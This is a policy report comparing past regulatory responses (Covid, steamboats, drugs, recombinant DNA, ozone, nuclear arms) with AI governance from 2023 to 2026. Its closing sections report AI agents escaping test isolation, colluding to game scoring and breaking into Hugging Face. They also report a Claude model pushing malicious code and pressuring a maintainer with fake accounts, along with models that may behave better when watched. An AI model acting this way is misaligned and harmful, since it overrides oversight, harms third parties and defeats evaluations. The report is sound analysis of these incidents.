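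A legislature can write an expiry date into a law, so that keeping the law requires a new vote. The official inquiry into Britain's pandemic response recommends time limits and regular reporting for emergency powers. Time limits work well for a danger that passes, such as an epidemic. If a danger grows every year, though, the rules against it might expire when they are most needed, because legislators are busy with something else or cannot agree. Higgs's argument supports rules that lapse by default, while punctuated equilibrium supports rules that continue until someone shows they are unnecessary. The better choice depends on whether an outdated restriction would do more harm than a missing one.

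### Spring 2020

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, much as the capability index does in the simple model at the start of this report. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson put the doubling time of Britain's epidemic in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days. Government advisers had at first assumed it was about five or six days, so they thought they had more time than they did.

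The table shows how far infections would have grown after 8 March under each assumption. The 5.5-day figure represents the advisers' early view. The dates come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, except for 8 March, which comes from a passage of the full report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025).

| Date in March 2020 | What happened | Growth if infections doubled every 4 days | Growth if they doubled every 5.5 days |
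|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The UK had 273 known cases; parts of northern Italy locked down | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | It was clear that true cases were several times higher than estimated | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 16 | The government advised people to keep apart and isolate | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 23 | The government ordered a lockdown | 13 times | 6.6 times |

Real growth had probably slowed by the last row, because people had begun to avoid each other. Even so, by the time of the lockdown almost 300 people had died, and London's intensive care units were on course to be full within ten days.

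Ten days from clear evidence to a national lockdown is extremely fast for a government, but infections still doubled two and a half times in that period. METR's time horizons were recently doubling every 3.6 months. A danger that grew at that rate would double two and a half times in nine months, and few legislatures pass major laws that quickly.

The Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths. The figure comes from a model by Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). In June 2020, Ferguson had already estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths by at least half (*Coronavirus deaths 'could have been halved if UK entered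 lockdown week earlier'*, ITV News, 2020).

Johnston reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact, and object that people had already cut their contacts before the lockdown. The 48% reduction in deaths is an estimate, since nobody can rerun the epidemic, but the model seems to allow for at least some of the change in behaviour. If infections had kept doubling every four days, they would have more than tripled in the final week before the lockdown, and acting a week earlier would have prevented about 70% of deaths. A 48% reduction implies that infections did not quite double in that week.

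The objection also does little to justify the delay. If voluntary changes were already slowing the virus, the government had a good reason to ask for them sooner. The Inquiry found that earlier restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter, or unnecessary. When a danger grows exponentially, a government that acts late usually has to act more harshly, because a mild measure that would have worked at the start is no longer enough.

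In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown at that stage. Ministers in London imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, and England had to lock down again on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented the November one. Ministers in Wales were advised on 5 October to act but waited until the 23rd. The comparison is imperfect because the virus was not equally widespread in every nation and the four governments had different powers and budgets.

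Scotland's government had one early success, but it was not reliably quick after that. When the more infectious Alpha variant spread in late 2020, all four governments waited to act until infections were critical, even though such a variant was foreseeable. They did better with the Delta variant in 2021, when they delayed plans to relax restrictions until more people were vaccinated. Governments can learn to respond faster, but it took these four about a year and several deadly waves of the same disease.

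### Institutions that adjust routinely

Some political scientists compare democratic governments to thermostats. When policy falls short, voters ask for more, and when it goes too far, they ask for less. This comparison suits some institutions well. Social Security in the United States has adjusted to rising prices both in sudden jumps and steadily. It paid its first monthly pensions in 1940, and Congress first raised them to match rising prices in 1950, by 77%. Until 1975, pensions went up only when Congress passed a law. Since then they have followed consumer prices automatically, usually rising by a few percent a year.

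Central banks also adjust routinely, but they use judgement. The economist John Taylor proposed a simple guide in 1993. When the economy is running at its normal level, the guide sets the interest rate, *i*, from the rate of inflation, *π*, both in percent:

*i* = *π* + 2 + 0.5(*π* − 2)

At 2% inflation, the formula gives an interest rate of 4%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate, a strictly proportionate response. Central banks do not follow the formula mechanically, but they usually adjust rates in small steps and reverse them when conditions change.

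The table compares three systems of routine adjustment. The last column shows how much a capability index would grow between scheduled decisions if it doubled every six months.

| System | Who makes the change | Usual interval | Growth of the index in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rates | A committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | About six and a half weeks | 1.2 times |
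| Social Security pensions | Nobody; a formula applies | One year | 4 times |
| US National Electrical Code | Expert committees | Three years | 64 times |

The electrical code is a set of safety standards for wiring, which states and cities adopt in their own time. Experts must review it every three years, even if no disaster has drawn attention to the rules. That schedule works for wiring but would be far too slow for AI.

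These systems avoid much of the friction that Baumgartner and Jones describe. The legislature has already agreed on the goal and handed over the power to act, so a change does not need a new majority. With a fixed timetable or formula, the issue does not have to compete for attention. Officials can see from reliable, frequent statistics how far they are from the goal, and since each step is small, they can take it before they are certain.

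However, regular meetings do not guarantee good judgement. US inflation reached 5% in May 2021, when the Federal Reserve's interest rate was close to zero. The central bank expected inflation to pass and did not raise the rate until March 2022. It then had to raise the rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. Its committee had good figures and met on schedule throughout, so the delay came from a mistaken forecast, not from friction or inattention.

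An AI regulator could copy a central bank's timetable and delegated power. It could, for example, meet every six weeks to lengthen or shorten the waiting period before companies use a new model in AI research. Its measurements would be much worse than a central bank's, given the limits of METR's tests. It would also restrict a few very rich companies, which have more reason to challenge each decision than the millions of people who pay slightly more for a mortgage when interest rates rise.

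Creating such a regulator would still take a burst of political will. In 1997 a new British government announced, within a week of winning an election, that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The Bank has since made hundreds of routine decisions without another such burst. A legislature that usually acts in bursts can therefore make proportionate responses possible by using one burst to create a body that adjusts the rules later.

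A formula would remove the need for regular decisions, but it would repeat any mistake in its design. The 1972 law that linked Social Security pensions to prices counted inflation twice for future pensioners, so their benefits were set to rise much too fast. Congress corrected the mistake in 1977. A rule that tied safety duties to a single AI benchmark could go wrong in a similar way, especially if companies learned to keep their scores just below the threshold.

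## How earlier dangerous technologies were brought under rules

In 1852 the US Congress created a permanent board of experts to supervise steamboats, 36 years after the first major boiler explosion. The board could change safety rules without waiting for a new law. People often cite steamboats, medicines, recombinant DNA, ozone-damaging gases and nuclear weapons when they argue about how governments will handle AI. These cases differ greatly in how long the response took and in whether the rules tightened or loosened afterwards.

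### Steamboats

The first major steamboat explosion, on the *Washington*, happened in 1816. Engineers could build steam engines but had only a rough idea of how they worked, and scientists disagreed about why boilers burst. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a history of early American government, describes how slowly Congress reacted. An explosion in New York Harbor in 1824 led to a bill, which failed because Congress was busy with other things. Explosions killed 273 more people between 1825 and 1830. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833 but did not get one.

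After a boiler explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury funded the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 they sent Congress a draft law requiring inspectors to test boilers at three times their normal pressure and builders to use certain metals in plates of a minimum thickness.

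The U.S. Congress finally passed a law in July 1838, less than three months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* left out nearly all of the institute's advice and only required inspectors to give their opinion on whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use". The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars and could look for a more lenient one in another district. Explosions continued, and seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the next law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

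In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced freelance steamboat inspectors with government ones, who had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. The inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers, and a new board wrote further rules as it learned from accidents. The pressure test was half as strict as the one the Franklin Institute had proposed, and Mashaw could find no scientific reason for the change. He credits the law's success mainly to the permanent inspectors and their power to fill gaps in the rules.

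Official figures showed deaths falling from 1,571 in the five years before the law to 315 in the five years after it. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an unpublished draft, compiled better data for the western rivers and adjusted for distance travelled. Their figures imply that explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, although travel had increased. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile travelled were about 63% below the earlier trend. The earlier law, from 1838, had no detectable effect.

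In the same data, steamboat explosions per mile fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and the years around 1850, as builders improved pumps, gauges and iron. This casts doubt on the idea that steamboats were getting more dangerous until the government stepped in. But people travelled about 36 times as far in 1851 as in 1825, so the number of explosions still rose from 4 to 10, and the public read about more disasters even though each trip was safer. The same could happen with AI if each model were safer to use than the last but people used the new models far more.

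### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could legally sell a poisonous medicine that nobody had tested. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a stronger law and collected examples to show why, including an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. The bill still spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 act.

In 1937 a chemist at a Tennessee company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug for infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the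 remaining bottles. It could legally seize them because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

Congress added a section on new drugs to the stalled bill and passed it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

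The second reform came about in much the same way. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements misled them. His bill was losing momentum by 1962. Doctors in dozens of countries had been recommending a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies had been born with severe defects. Kefauver told the press about the drug in July. In October both houses of Congress unanimously passed a version of his bill that included new provisions from the FDA, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

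The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. But the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors for loosely supervised trials, and 17 affected babies were born in the United States, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The 1962 amendments closed this gap by regulating trials. A disaster can also help legislators pass measures that would have done little to prevent it. The amendments required companies to prove that new drugs worked, but thalidomide was quite effective as a sedative, and its fault was that it was dangerous.

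The stricter rules reduced the number of new drugs, though other causes may have contributed. The FDA had approved an average of 46 a year before the amendments, and it approved about 16 a year in the following decade. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, and the new test was meant to keep those out. Critics argued that the test also delayed good drugs and raised prices.

American drug rules have mostly tightened since then, but the FDA can ease them for a particular product. In 1998 it let a company sell thalidomide for a complication of leprosy. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to take monthly pregnancy tests. The FDA designed these safeguards around the known risk of birth defects, instead of banning the drug or treating it like any other.

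### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called *recombinant DNA*. The biochemist Paul Berg had made a molecule containing DNA from a virus linked to tumours. A colleague worried that such molecules could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is widely used in laboratories. Nobody had been hurt, but Berg agreed to stop. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. All the researchers complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

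About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that work should resume under strict rules, and that containment "should match the estimated risk as closely as possible", in the words of *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. This was an almost purely proportionate response, but the scientists had very little data, so they had to guess the risk.

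The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest required ordinary good practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. On the day the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated meeting on whether to ban the work entirely, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

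NIH could describe the precautions for even its highest safety level in detail because laboratories already used them for the deadliest known germs. Anthropic had no similar tested precautions when it wrote its AI safety levels in 2023.

The DNA rules then loosened. Experiments produced no dangerous organisms, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. The guidelines included a provision for amending them, according to the National Library of Medicine, but LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, thought they lacked a clear process for timely revision. Proposals to revise the rules could therefore look like attempts to break them, he writes in his foreword to *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, a memoir by Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time. By 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution,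 was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

Fredrickson adds that the restrictions made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Any policy that starts strict has this problem, because some of the evidence for easing the rules has to come from the work they forbid. NIH got around it partly because it had banned very little outright. Researchers could do most experiments in a sufficiently secure laboratory, and the committee learned from the results which precautions it could drop.

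Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists did hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments over the next three decades without any documented harm to public health. Those who doubted the danger in 1975 were therefore right, but they could not have proved it then. A short delay was reasonable to protect against a risk that nobody could estimate.

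### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry and calculation, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted.

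In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the negotiators acted on strong but incomplete evidence. Halving use was also not enough, because the gases last for decades and would have continued to build up. In 1990 the members agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have since extended the protocol to other chemicals, including a group of gases added in 2016 that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

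The treaty's design made this easier. Expert panels must review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds vote can then bind all members to faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, without ratification by national parliaments. The only slow step is adding a new chemical, which needs ratification. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help pay for new equipment.

Of the five cases, the regulation of CFCs comes closest to rules that tighten smoothly as evidence accumulates. Even so, the first international limits took 13 years. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly still, because old CFCs remain in the air. An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

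### Nuclear weapons

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb warned of an arms race before anyone had used it. In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

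The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons before setting up controls. The American plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

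The first treaty to limit both American and Soviet nuclear weapons came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. By then the American arsenal had grown from about ten bombs to about 28,000 warheads. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground tests continued because governments could not agree on the inspections needed to police them. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had tested them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they held roughly 70,000 warheads.

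The partial rules on nuclear weapons probably did some good. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the rules have sometimes been loosened. For example, the United States left a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons for AI from the 1946 plan. They found that radical proposals for international control can win wide support when people face an extreme danger, though the support may be weak or cynical. That is mildly encouraging for advocates of a treaty to slow AI. The main obstacle in 1946 was the order of the steps, and an AI treaty would face the same obstacle because each side would want the other to stop first and prove that it had.

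### How long the responses took

The table shows one delay counted from when informed people knew about the danger and another from the event that finally led to action. The starting dates are matters of judgement, especially for medicines, where they mark when serious work began in Congress.

| Response | Danger known | Trigger | Delay from knowledge | Delay from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat law, 1838 | 1816 | *Moselle* explosion, April 1838 | 22 years | Under 3 months |
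| Steamboat law, 1852 | 1816 | Seven explosions in eight months | 36 years | Up to 8 months |
| Drug law, 1938 | 1933 | Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | 5 years | 8 months |
| Drug law, 1962 | 1959 | Thalidomide in the press, July 1962 | 3 years | 3 months |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | 1973 | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | 3 years | 23 months, with the riskiest work suspended for the first 7 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | 13 years | 28 months |
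| Partial test ban, 1963 | 1945 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 18 years | 10 months |

Nearly all of the delay came before a disaster or a scare prompted action. After that, Congress needed only a few months, and even a treaty between enemies took less than a year. If an index of AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in three months and 2.5 in eight, so legislators who moved that fast would be writing rules for systems not very different from the ones that had alarmed them. In the 28 months that the ozone negotiators needed, the index would grow by a factor of about 25.

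However, governments responded quickly in these cases because much of the work was already done. Congress had already been debating both drug bills for years. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in 1838 before the *Moselle* exploded. The test ban followed years of negotiation. The time from trigger to response is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government could respond to an AI disaster it had not prepared for.

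Speed also did not guarantee a good rule. The 1838 steamboat law passed faster than any other measure in the table, but it was weak, even though a much better draft from the Franklin Institute was available. The law had no measurable effect, and Congress took another 14 years to pass a stronger one.

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which the response started before the technology had done any harm. The researchers themselves raised the alarm, and they could stop their own experiments without asking anyone. Leading AI researchers have also raised the alarm, but most of them work for companies that would lose money by stopping.

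### Why some rules could adjust

Under the ozone rules, the DNA rules and the 1852 steamboat law, a standing group of experts studied new evidence, and someone could change the rules on their advice without a new statute or treaty. This shared feature is more basic than scheduled reviews, a common explanation for the success of the ozone and DNA rules. Scheduled reviews fit the ozone case well, but the DNA rules loosened within a few years even though Walters thought their main problem was the lack of a clear process for revision. A timetable does help, because it stops people from treating each revision as a crisis.

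AI companies and governments could create such a group fairly easily, but it would have more trouble getting evidence it could trust. An AI model might behave better because it is being watched, unlike a boiler or a bacterium. Evidence about boilers and bacteria also stayed useful for years, while each new AI model partly replaces the one that testers have just studied.

It also helped that a few organisations controlled the activity. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could punish anyone who broke the rules. In 1980 a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised DNA treatment on two patients abroad, and NIH took action against his grants. The most capable AI models also come from a handful of companies, but older capabilities spread to many developers as costs fall. No public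 body pays for most AI research, so a government would have to use the law or control the supply of chips to get the kind of power NIH had.

The ozone treaty also had the advantage that companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed limits for years but supported an international agreement from 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. No safer product can do everything that a more capable AI model does. The nearest equivalent is for companies to earn more from their existing models, which they could do under a cap on computing power for research. That would replace some of the lost income, but companies would still lose the chance to build the leading system first.

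Hidden violations were also fairly easy to find. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The 1963 test ban relied on similar methods. An AI training run leaves no such trace in the air. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of power and specialised chips, but inspectors cannot tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

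Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. The convention was a treaty between states, but it had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. The Asilomar meeting was organised by individual scientists, and researchers kept to a voluntary pause on experiments. But they published their work openly, depended on the same funders and had no rival army to fear, so their example is weak evidence of how governments would treat an unverified promise to slow AI.

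Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, such as those over stem cells or genetically modified crops. He argues that in 1975 the scientists settled the matter before determined opposition had formed, and that the newer disputes involve economic interests and deep conflicts over values. He was not writing about AI, but both obstacles apply to it. The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1975, although Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique a few months before the meeting. By 2026 AI companies had enormous revenues, and investors had bet on further progress.

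Asilomar also succeeded partly because it limited its agenda. Critics complained that the scientists had ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg replies that those possibilities were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the immediate risk to health. This worked because the other problems took years to arrive. When scientists were ready to try gene therapy in the 1980s, the NIH committee still existed and took on the review of their proposals. If AI progress is fast, a body that deals with today's misuse first and leaves loss of control for later may have to handle both at once.

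### The trouble with famous cases

People remember these five cases because each ended in a well-known law, treaty or set of rules, so the list leaves out dangers that governments ignored, such as leaded petrol. Workers who made the lead additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and health experts warned the US government about the additive the next year. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Adding this case to the table would make the typical response look much slower.

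The list also makes disasters look like a more reliable cause of laws than they are. The explosions of 1824 and 1830 shocked the public but led to no safety law. In 1937 the head of the FDA reminded people that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already caused deaths and blindness and was still doing so, but Congress had not acted on those injuries. A historian who starts from the 1938 act will find the sulfanilamide deaths behind it and can miss the other drug disasters of the 1930s, most of which changed little. An AI incident that frightens people for a few weeks could easily lead to no new law either.

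Famous cases can also make rules seem more necessary or effective than they were. Some feared technologies turned out to be safe enough without special rules, and few people write their histories. Even where a law did follow, it may get credit for progress that was already under way. Langlois and colleagues think that government research on boilers may have done more for safety than regulation did. The steamboat data cannot settle this, because the research overlapped with improvements in engineering. If they are right, funding better research on AI safety might also achieve more than a typical law.

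The most serious bias concerns disasters that nobody can recover from. Congress was still there to learn from every steamboat explosion and every poisoning by medicine, and most passengers and patients were unharmed. Nuclear weapons are the only one of the five technologies that could have destroyed the institutions meant to control them. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but this is weak evidence that the rules were adequate, because people could look back on that record only if it had gone reasonably well. A permanent loss of human control over AI, which some people fear, would be a disaster of this kind, and the other four cases offer little guidance on it.

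## How companies and governments responded to AI from 2023 to 2026

In the three years since Barnett's prediction, AI has become far more capable, governments have passed laws and signed accords about it, and a group of AI agents has broken into another company's computers without being told to. Companies sometimes changed course within weeks, while binding laws took years. In the United States, the main federal rule is no longer in force.

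### Binding rules

President Joe Biden signed the first binding American AI measure on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His executive order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing power, so the order did not affect existing systems but would apply automatically as companies built larger ones.

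President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model to pass the order's reporting threshold. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because they can do both without a vote in Congress.

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to undo, but it took far longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with no separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those rules during negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT came out. An index of AI capability that doubled every six months would grow about 160-fold in that time.

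The rules are fairly well suited to a changing technology. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations must assess and reduce its most serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act, much as the steamboat board could change its safety rules. The act's duties for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and education were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It did so partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

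California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including for not following its own published plan, but cannot stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

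These laws have at least changed what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. Officials can hold the company to what the document says, though it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI behaves differently.

Congress and the Trump administration spent much of 2025 debating whether states should regulate AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan that would have discouraged state AI laws for years. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Congress did pass one binding law, the Take It Down Act, which addressed a harm voters could easily picture. The act, which Trump signed in May, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

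### A warning from OpenAI's own tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and some login details. OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working.

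METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour without taking payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The investigators only rarely found agents that seemed to want to deceive people.

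OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although agents had been using such message boards since May. The findings are therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about how well OpenAI handled it.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, said in Patel (2026), *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Her account there helps explain why. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which they had not intended. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying, as customers want, and this persistence led to a coordinated break-in, although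 nobody had asked the agents to attack a company or cooperate with each other.

The agents also left an unusually readable record in their written reasoning. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. A later incident might be harder to understand, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A more capable group of agents could also do so much damage that people would no longer call the incident a warning.

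### How long it took people to notice

OpenAI had earlier warnings, but they did not reach the people who needed them. The table's count starts in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents going online without permission.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that the agents had caused, then lets the tests resume | 6 weeks |
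| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 7 weeks |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Nearly 8 weeks |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 8 weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 13 weeks |

OpenAI identified and disclosed the cause only two days after the alert. Nearly all of the delay came before the alert. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests.

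OpenAI already had some of the countermeasures it needed, but it did not apply the protections in its public products to these tests, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. When it later repeated the test, it found that the instructions and software from ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, which made the test easier to pass.

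OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July and added a week later that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. It did not describe the earlier signs until August. California's SB 53 may not have required a report, because the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, but it requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

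The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, had a similar accident that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without some safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no harm. It published its study of the causes, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, in October 2026, about three months after the test. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would have grown by almost 80% in those three months.

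The delay produced some useful evidence. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have better aims or may just be better at recognising a test.

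### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded far faster than any legislature. On 7 August it found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and slowed its release. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of such ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

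On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing of its strongest models with tools. If the monitoring raises a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

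The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company that commits that much computing power and delays its main research is doing more than improving its image. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

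But the slowdown was short. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and it launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. From 20 September to 1 October it paused again, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its later account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August measures were supposed to prevent that kind of failure.

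The second pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The agencies reported no loss of private information. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

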